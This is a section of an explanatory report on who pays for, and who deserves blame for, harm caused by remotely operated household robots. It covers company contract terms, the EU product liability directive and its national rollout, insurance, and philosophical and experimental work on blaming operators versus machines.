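1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) cap the company's total liability at the customer's $200 deposit. The cap covers claims for breach of contract, breach of warranty and negligence, "to the maximum extent legally permitted". The terms also exclude indirect losses. California law governs them, but the liability section is meant to be only as broad as New Jersey law permits, probably because New Jersey has a strict law against misleading terms in consumer contracts.

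The cap is less alarming for an injured owner than it looks, because it is in the pre-order terms. Anyone who later buys or rents NEO must accept separate Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at the time of purchase and which will matter far more if the robot hurts somebody. The pre-order terms also describe product specifications as a general illustration and not a warranty, so a buyer should check which promises the later contract repeats.

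If the Terms of Sale contained the same cap, it would probably not stop the child's claim. California does not let sellers contract out of strict liability for injuries to consumers, and it generally does not enforce advance releases for *gross negligence*, an extreme lack of care. The child also never agreed to the terms. California courts have enforced some releases that parents signed for their children's sports and recreation, so a provider might try a similar clause, but a robot carrying a glass through the family's own kitchen is very different from a voluntary sport.

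A cap is more likely to limit a customer's claim for a chipped worktop or a cancelled chore. Another clause in the pre-order terms excuses 1X from delays and failures caused by events outside its control, including disruptions to communications and electric power. In a sale contract, that clause might excuse a provider whose robot did not finish the laundry because the internet failed. It should not excuse the provider if the robot has no safe hold, because every provider can foresee a lost connection.

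Tau's customers accept a different contract. The Gadgeteer's account of it covers footage, refunds and stopping a visit, but not injuries. A robot's user may also not be its owner. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the four-legged robot Spot remains the company's property throughout the lease. A household that rents a robot should therefore check who pays if the robot is damaged, such as when a child pushes it downstairs.

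### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has settled several questions that American courts still decide case by case. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that reach the EU market or enter service there after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

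Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and its developer is a manufacturer. If Weave sold its laundry robot in Europe and a defective policy from Physical Intelligence injured someone, both companies could be liable, and the injured person could claim full compensation from either.

The directive would also cover a cleaning service that never sells its robots, because it applies to products that a company puts to commercial use in the EU for the first time, even if nobody has sold them there. A service that buys robots already on the market and substantially alters them can count as their manufacturer. Tau fits its own cameras and claws to Unitree hardware, so either rule could apply if it expanded to Europe.

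Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. In the broken-glass incident, a provider could not defend itself by proving that the robot gripped glasses properly until a recent update. Releasing a better version later does not prove that the old one was defective, so a provider can fix the grip without admitting liability.

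The European Parliament and Council write in the directive's explanatory notes that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, for example through machine learning, should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect. For a robot with weekly updates, that knowledge can include what was discovered while the manufacturer still controlled the software. The defence would be hard to use once the fleet's logs had begun to record slipping glasses.

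The directive does not make manufacturers liable for failures of the internet connection itself, but a product that relies on the internet and becomes unsafe when it loses the connection can be defective. A court could apply similar reasoning to the 0.8-second network delay, since a grip controller on the robot would not have depended on the connection.

### Whether a remote operator counts as part of the product

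The directive does not apply to services as such, but it does cover a *related service* if that service is under the manufacturer's control. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The examples in the explanatory notes all run on software: live traffic data for a navigation system, health monitoring, temperature control for a smart fridge and a voice assistant.

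NEO's Expert Mode fits part of the definition well because 1X supplies it and, without it, the robot could not do chores it has not learned. But a person steering a robot arm is doing manual work through a digital link, which looks more like a cleaner's service than like traffic data. A court might treat the console, the video link and the takeover software as parts of the product, and the operator's judgment as a service.

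That split would decide some cases. If the operator opened the robot's hand because the software had failed to match it to their own, the child would have a claim under the directive. If the software worked and the operator dropped the glass, the child might have to rely on national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. Providers are safest assuming that they could face either kind of claim.

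### Proving the case in Europe

The child's family can use the directive to get the control log. If the family presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in an easily understood form. A folder of raw joint positions might not be enough. The court must also protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate. The provider can ask for evidence too, such as video from the family's kitchen camera.

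The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The provider fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the explanatory notes, this includes lacking a log that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.

A robot that drops a glass while walking across a kitchen might meet the last condition, though a provider could reply that people drop glasses too. In complex cases, if the family still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its link to the injury after the disclosure, it only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The European Parliament and Council cite machine learning as a source of such difficulty and write that the injured person should not have to explain how the AI works. The provider can rebut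 any of these presumptions, and a detailed log would be its best evidence.

The directive treats a careless parent differently than California law does. The provider's liability does not fall because a third party helped to cause the accident. It may fall if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. A child is not responsible for a parent, so the provider in the earlier example would owe the child all $25,000 instead of $21,000, assuming that national law compensates for pain. The provider might be able to recover some of that from the parent. A parent is responsible for a child, so if the glass had cut the parent because the child had pulled on the robot's arm, a court could reduce the parent's compensation.

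Providers cannot use a contract to limit or exclude what they owe an injured person under the directive, so a cap like the one in 1X's pre-order terms would have no effect on such a claim. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the new rules remove the 500-euro deductible for property damage. In principle, the family could therefore recover even the price of the glass, unless they used it only for business.

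The injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the robot reached the market. An ordinary update does not restart the ten years, but a *substantial modification* does. For example, an update might enable a laundry robot to cook when its maker had not considered cooking in the original risk assessment. The robot would then have a new purpose and a new hazard, so the law would treat it as a new product from that date. Such an update might even bring a robot from before December 2026 under the new rules.

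### Which countries were ready in December 2026

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. By September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith. Twelve more had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

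Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in early October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the EU deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky).

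The delays matter because an injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until national law includes it. After the deadline, courts have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A family in Vienna could therefore have weaker rights than one in Munich over the same fault in the same robot.

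The national laws also differ. Lanphear and colleagues note that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make the presumption easier to get. It is unclear whether the directive allows that. Finland does not let manufacturers use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. These lawyers write for companies that defend such claims, so they emphasise the risk that people will sue wherever the rules suit them best. After a household accident, there is usually less choice about where to sue, because the family, the robot and the injury are all in one country.

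### The AI liability law that the EU dropped

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims that depend on somebody's fault by making it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems and to link a person's fault to what an AI system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

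Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026, while centre-right members argued that the EU needed less regulation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, and does not give an injured child a right to compensation. For household robots, the lack of such a law matters most when a human operator makes the mistake, because the product liability directive may not cover it. The child's family then depends on national negligence law, which varies by country.

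### Safety rules and reasonable care

Safety rules affect both kinds of claim. Breaking a mandatory rule can lead a court in Europe to presume that the product was defective, and in the United States it is strong evidence of negligence. Voluntary standards carry less weight, but a court can use them as evidence of what a careful company would do.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. For machines that can change their behaviour through learning, it requires a record of the decisions their safety software makes, which the maker must keep for a year. The record is for regulators, but the requirement could also help someone injured by a household robot. If the regulation covers the robot and the robot cannot record these decisions, a court could presume that it is defective.

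It is debatable whether the regulation covers household robots, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A washing machine is clearly such an appliance, but a two-legged robot that walks among children and carries pans has hazards much closer to those of industrial machinery. Regulators have also treated personal care robots as machinery before.

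The AI Act could add duties on risk management, logging and human oversight where AI performs a safety function in a regulated product. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2027, so they did not bind providers in December 2026. Stanciuc reports that a later package of changes, the AI omnibus, weakened the act and delayed a core part of it.

The closest international standard is ISO 13482, on the safety of personal care robots. Its 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It predates the learned policies in today's household robots. Standards bodies are working on ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids. That standard is meant for industrial settings, where employers can train staff and keep children out.

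A court can find a company negligent even if it followed a standard. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but a US appeals court held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A household robot provider could face the same argument for omitting a grip controller or a local stop button, even if none of its competitors had one.

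### Claims and insurance

In an early claim over a household robot, Airbnb host Sean Donovan is suing The Bot Company in San Francisco for $12,383. He alleges that its workers booked his house under false pretences and used it to test a six-foot robot, according to The Next Web's *Kyle Vogt’s Bot Company is being sued* (2026). He says he counted more than 30 people coming and going over 11 nights, and found a scratched dining table, a chipped bathroom tile and a mug with its handle glued back on.

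These are allegations, and the article does not report who or what was controlling the robot. That may hardly matter to Donovan's claim, because if the company's staff brought in its robot without permission, the company could be responsible whether a worker, an operator or a policy chipped the tile.

Cars offer a better comparison for shared control. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash in Florida involving a car on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages. So a company can be liable for a badly designed system even when the person in control was mostly to blame. The comparison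 is limited because the driver was Tesla's customer, while a household robot's operator usually works for the provider.

A startup with eight robots may not have enough money to compensate someone for a serious burn, so whether a successful claim is paid may depend on the startup's insurance. A business would normally rely on a general liability policy that includes cover for its products. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Insurers and providers could disagree about whether such an exclusion applies to a network that generates movements instead of text. A provider should get its insurer's answer in writing before its robots enter homes.

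A family's home insurance would not fill the gap in the broken-glass case. Standard American policies pay when a household member carelessly injures a guest, but generally not when the injured person is a relative living in the home. If the robot cut a visiting child, the policy might cover the parents' share of the fault. If it cut their own child, they would depend on health insurance and the provider.

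The EU directive does not require providers to carry insurance. It allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people whose claims fail because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. Someone deciding whether to let a robot into their home can ask the provider for a certificate of insurance, and should check that the policy covers remote operation, injuries to people who did not sign the contract, and the country where the operator works.

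## Whether the operator deserves the blame

Having to pay for an injury is different from being at fault for it. A provider may owe a child compensation for a loose wire that no inspection could have found, and an operator can be careless all afternoon without hurting anyone. Four kinds of responsibility are easy to confuse:

- *Causing harm* means that what somebody did, or failed to do, made a difference to it.
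- *Legal liability* means that the law makes somebody pay.
- *Blameworthiness* means that somebody acted wrongly, could have acted better and has no good excuse, so anger or discipline would be fair.
- *A duty to explain and repair* means owing the people affected an honest account and an effort to put things right.

In one invented case, an operator lifts a mug by a handle that someone in the family has glued on badly, and the mug falls and breaks. The operator caused the breakage but did nothing wrong. Probably nobody is liable, but the provider should still tell the family what happened.

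In another home, an operator reads messages on a phone while the robot carries scissors past a sleeping baby. No harm results, so nobody is liable, but the operator deserves blame. In a third home, the robot drops a glass while a careful operator is steering it, because a manager had switched off its automatic grip control to save battery power. The manager is to blame and the company is liable. The company also owes the family an explanation, since it holds the control log.

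An operator who is blamed can lose their job even when the company pays for the damage. *Who is responsible?* (2025) discusses the view that blame evolved as a tool for controlling behaviour and enforcing cooperation. It also reports a bias towards attributing good outcomes to a large group and bad ones to fewer people.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect a machine they barely controlled by absorbing the blame when it goes wrong, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. She supports the argument's three premises with well-known accidents.

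She starts from the premise that many people share control of an automated system, including some who are far away when it fails. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators turned a fault into a partial meltdown by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. The control room also had no direct indicator of the cooling water level.

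The next premise is that designers limit what an operator can understand and do. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were used to monitoring it. One of them raised the nose so steeply that the computer classed the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it brought the warning back. Two pilots pushed their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel the other's input. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had begun replacing sensors of that type but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

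Elish argues that public accounts focus on the nearest person and treat the technology as sound. Less than two weeks after Three Mile Island, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off. Days after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later cleared the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

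If all three premises hold, the operator takes blame for failures that other people had more power to prevent. These cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Elish includes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public blamed the manufacturer, not the technicians, who had no way to see the malfunction. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiry had already identified the software error.

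A household operator faces much the same risk if the log records only who had control, as the broken-glass incident showed. The risk is also high if a provider requires operators to approve decisions they cannot check. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses teams of people and drones in disasters, gives the example of an operator who is blamed for approving a casualty's priority that they had no way to check.

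Some operators are careless, though, and deserve blame. A person who watches a film during a session, takes over without watching the recent video or moves objects to read private letters has wronged the household, however badly the provider designed the console. Excusing every operator would also remove a reason to be careful. Elish does not deny any of this, and accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island made the accident worse.

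An operator and a manager can both deserve blame. Investigators of the Uber crash looked into whether the safety driver had been streaming a television show. If she had, she could deserve blame, but so could the company, because it relied on one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people do badly.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed, while Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, worries that for some machines there may be no one who can fairly be blamed. He argues that it is fair to hold makers and operators responsible for a machine only if they can predict what it will do, which is impossible even in principle when the machine learns. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

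A household robot running a learned policy may loosen its grip on a wet glass even though no engineer wrote an instruction to do so. The operator who takes over may have no idea why the grip loosened.

The provider chose to put the policy in a kitchen when it could have waited. It can also foresee kinds of failure without predicting each one. No one could have predicted which of Figure's 420 trials in rented homes would fail, but after a result of 56 percent, further failures were foreseeable. Similarly, someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can foresee that it may bite a child without knowing which one. According to *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), the philosopher Köhler and colleagues argue that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover most supposed gaps in responsibility.

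A provider can also accept responsibility in advance. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) cites an argument by Champagne and Tonkens that people who supervise autonomous systems should take responsibility for deploying them, particularly in settings such as the military. A household provider could promise before the first visit to explain and repair any harm, whether the policy or the operator was controlling the robot.

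Such a promise settles who must explain a failure and repair the harm, but it cannot make anyone blameworthy. If a provider tests carefully and the robot then fails in a way no competent engineer would have expected, perhaps nobody deserves blame. This excuse quickly weakens as failures recur, because a provider that collects logs from its whole fleet can hardly claim to be surprised by a failure, such as a dropped glass, that those logs have already recorded many times.

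### Meaningful human control

One way to avoid such gaps is to design the system so that people keep real control of it. The idea of *meaningful human control* comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
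- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person should understand what the system can do, where it fails and what effects it is likely to have.

Neither condition requires a person to command every movement. A policy that slows the robot near children because its designers care about children's safety could satisfy the tracking condition while nobody is steering. An operator can also steer the robot and still lack meaningful control over it.

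Suppose a robot is walking towards a child at 1.4 metres a second and alerts an operator two seconds before it would hit the child. Drivers in the studies described earlier took 2.72 seconds on average to respond to a similar alert, so the robot would probably reach the child first. Even with the faster average of 1.14 seconds and a network delay of 0.3 seconds each way, the command to brake would arrive after 1.74 seconds. The robot would then be 36 centimetres from the child and, at the braking rate assumed earlier, would need 49 centimetres to stop.

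Tracking fails here, because neither the child's presence nor the operator's wish to protect the child changes the robot's movement in time. Tracing does not lead to the operator, who could not have known what the policy was about to do. It may lead to whoever decided that the robot should keep walking while it waited for help. If nobody at the company understood how long people take to respond, tracing fails altogether.

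By contrast, when an operator drives for the whole visit, the robot follows their commands, so it responds to their reasons as long as the picture is good and the delay is short. If they are well trained and steer into a lamp in plain view, both conditions point to them. But software may still control part of the movement. If Tau's balance software made a robot step backwards onto a child's foot, the operator would not have chosen that step, and tracing would lead to the people who built and tested the software.

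The tracking condition does not settle whose reasons should count most when, for example, a parent wants the robot to stop and the provider wants it to finish the chore. The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands the system, but that person may have had no power to change it.

### Experiments on blame in cars

Most of the evidence on how people divide blame comes from stories about cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) ran five studies in which participants read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In one story, both drivers failed to swerve and the car killed a pedestrian. In another, the main driver was on a safe course, but the backup driver swerved into the pedestrian.

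Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives these averages of the two ratings for the first study, which had 786 participants.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Both erred: main | Both erred: backup | Only backup erred: main | Only backup erred: backup |
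|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 | 16 | 87 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 | 22 | 81 |
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 | 21 | 84 |

When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both erred, they blamed the machine less than the human. The machine's blame rating was 11 to 15 points lower when it shared the car with a person than when both drivers were machines. Participants rated people and machines as about equally competent, so a low opinion of machines does not explain the difference.

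The effect was much smaller in more realistic tests. The human's rating exceeded the machine's by about 17 points out of 100 in the first study, by 11 in the fourth, in which 375 people read mock newspaper articles, and by less than 3 in the fifth, which used similar articles with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and Levine warn that juries may let carmakers off too lightly. Such a small gap in the fifth study is weak support for that prediction, although the Miami jury in the Tesla case assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver.

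People are not generally lenient towards machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants judged crashes in which either a person or a machine drove alone, and they blamed the machines more.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people a story in which a car drives itself for a long time, then suddenly asks the driver to take over, and the driver fails. The driver was either paying attention, using the car's screen or daydreaming. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to take over, but they blamed that driver about 10 points more than an attentive one. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no difference, and participants did not shift blame to the car or its maker.

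Many participants explained that the driver had chosen to use such a car and knew that it needed supervision. Beckers and colleagues did not tell them how badly people supervise automation, so better-informed participants might have answered differently. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), however, describes an earlier experiment in which people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control.

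### Experiments with robots and other AI

Whom people blame for a robot accident also depends on who seems to be in control. North Carolina State University researchers showed 164 people stories about workplace accidents. When a person was operating the robot, participants usually blamed the person. When the robot was autonomous and the person only monitored it, they usually blamed the robot, according to NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*. The study's abstract makes the weaker claim that autonomous robots received almost as much blame as humans.

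When two controllers share one robot body, it can be harder to blame just one of them. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), one robot appeared to have two identities, Ping and Pong. After a sorting mistake, 8 of 12 participants blamed both when the two shared the robot's whole body, but 8 of another 12 blamed only Pong when each had a separate part. A second task produced no clear difference. If a household robot blends commands from an operator and a policy, a family could also blame both, though neither Ping nor Pong was a remote worker.

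*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which people blamed whoever broke a norm, human or machine, and blaming one reduced the blame they gave the other. If a provider persuades a family that the operator was careless, the family may therefore pay less attention to the provider's own design.

*In the loop, out of sync* tested the tracking and tracing conditions. Its 780 participants read about a hospital AI that gave a patient too low a priority, and the patient died. They blamed the nurse about equally whether the nurse had to approve each decision or only had the power to intervene, and much less when the nurse had no control. In the second of two experiments, participants blamed the hospital's board and IT staff somewhat more when the system violated tracking and tracing, but they blamed the nurse just as much, which is close to what Elish would predict.

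These results only partly apply to household robots. The participants judged invented stories, mostly about deaths, while a household robot is more likely to cause a cut or break a lamp. A driver has usually chosen the car, but an operator is an employee who did not choose the robot, so the most common reason for blaming drivers applies less to operators. The family also cannot see the operator, and might blame them less because it sees only a robot, or more because a stranger was steering it. None of these experiments tested a remote operator working from delayed video.

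The experiments also measure how much people blame an operator, not how much blame the operator deserves. They are a good reason for a provider to decide before an accident, when nobody is angry, how it will judge its operators.

### A test of fair blame

Before blaming an operator, a provider or a family should ask whether the operator had four things:

- *Information*: could they see or hear the danger, and did they know what the robot was doing?
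- *Time*: could a trained person have understood the scene and sent a command that arrived before the harm?
- *Training*: had they practised this kind of chore and this kind of failure?
- *Authority*: could they stop the robot, slow it down or refuse the chore without being punished?

If any answer is no, the next step is to find out who caused the problem. It is usually somebody at the provider, but operators who look away from the screen or hide that they missed their training have caused it themselves. If all four answers are yes, the operator could have prevented the harm, and blame is fair if they failed to take reasonable care. The table applies the test to some invented cases.

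| What happened | What the operator lacked | Who deserves blame |
|---|---|---|
| The alert came two seconds before the robot hit a child | Time | Whoever let the robot keep walking |
| The robot backed into a child whom no camera showed | Information | Whoever approved the camera layout |
| An operator trained only for laundry spilled a hot pan | Training | Whoever assigned the job |
| The operator wanted to pause for a toddler, but a manager forbade it | Authority | Mainly the manager |
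| The operator was reading a phone and missed an alert | Nothing | The operator |
| The operator hurried and steered into a lamp in plain view | Nothing | The operator, and perhaps whoever set the pace |

The operator in the broken-glass case fails the test because there was too little time to act. With the slow connection, a command had to leave by 3.4 seconds to arrive before the glass fell. Even at normal connection speed, the news that the operator had control could not have reached the console before then.

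An operator needs real authority to deserve the blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people overseeing a system felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. A stop button gives an operator little choice if every pause counts against their pay.

Whether or not they pass the test, operators owe the family an honest account of what they saw and did. They can give one only if the log includes what was on their screen, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also recommends recording. If the provider did not record the screen, it should give the operator the benefit of the doubt, because the provider decided what to log.
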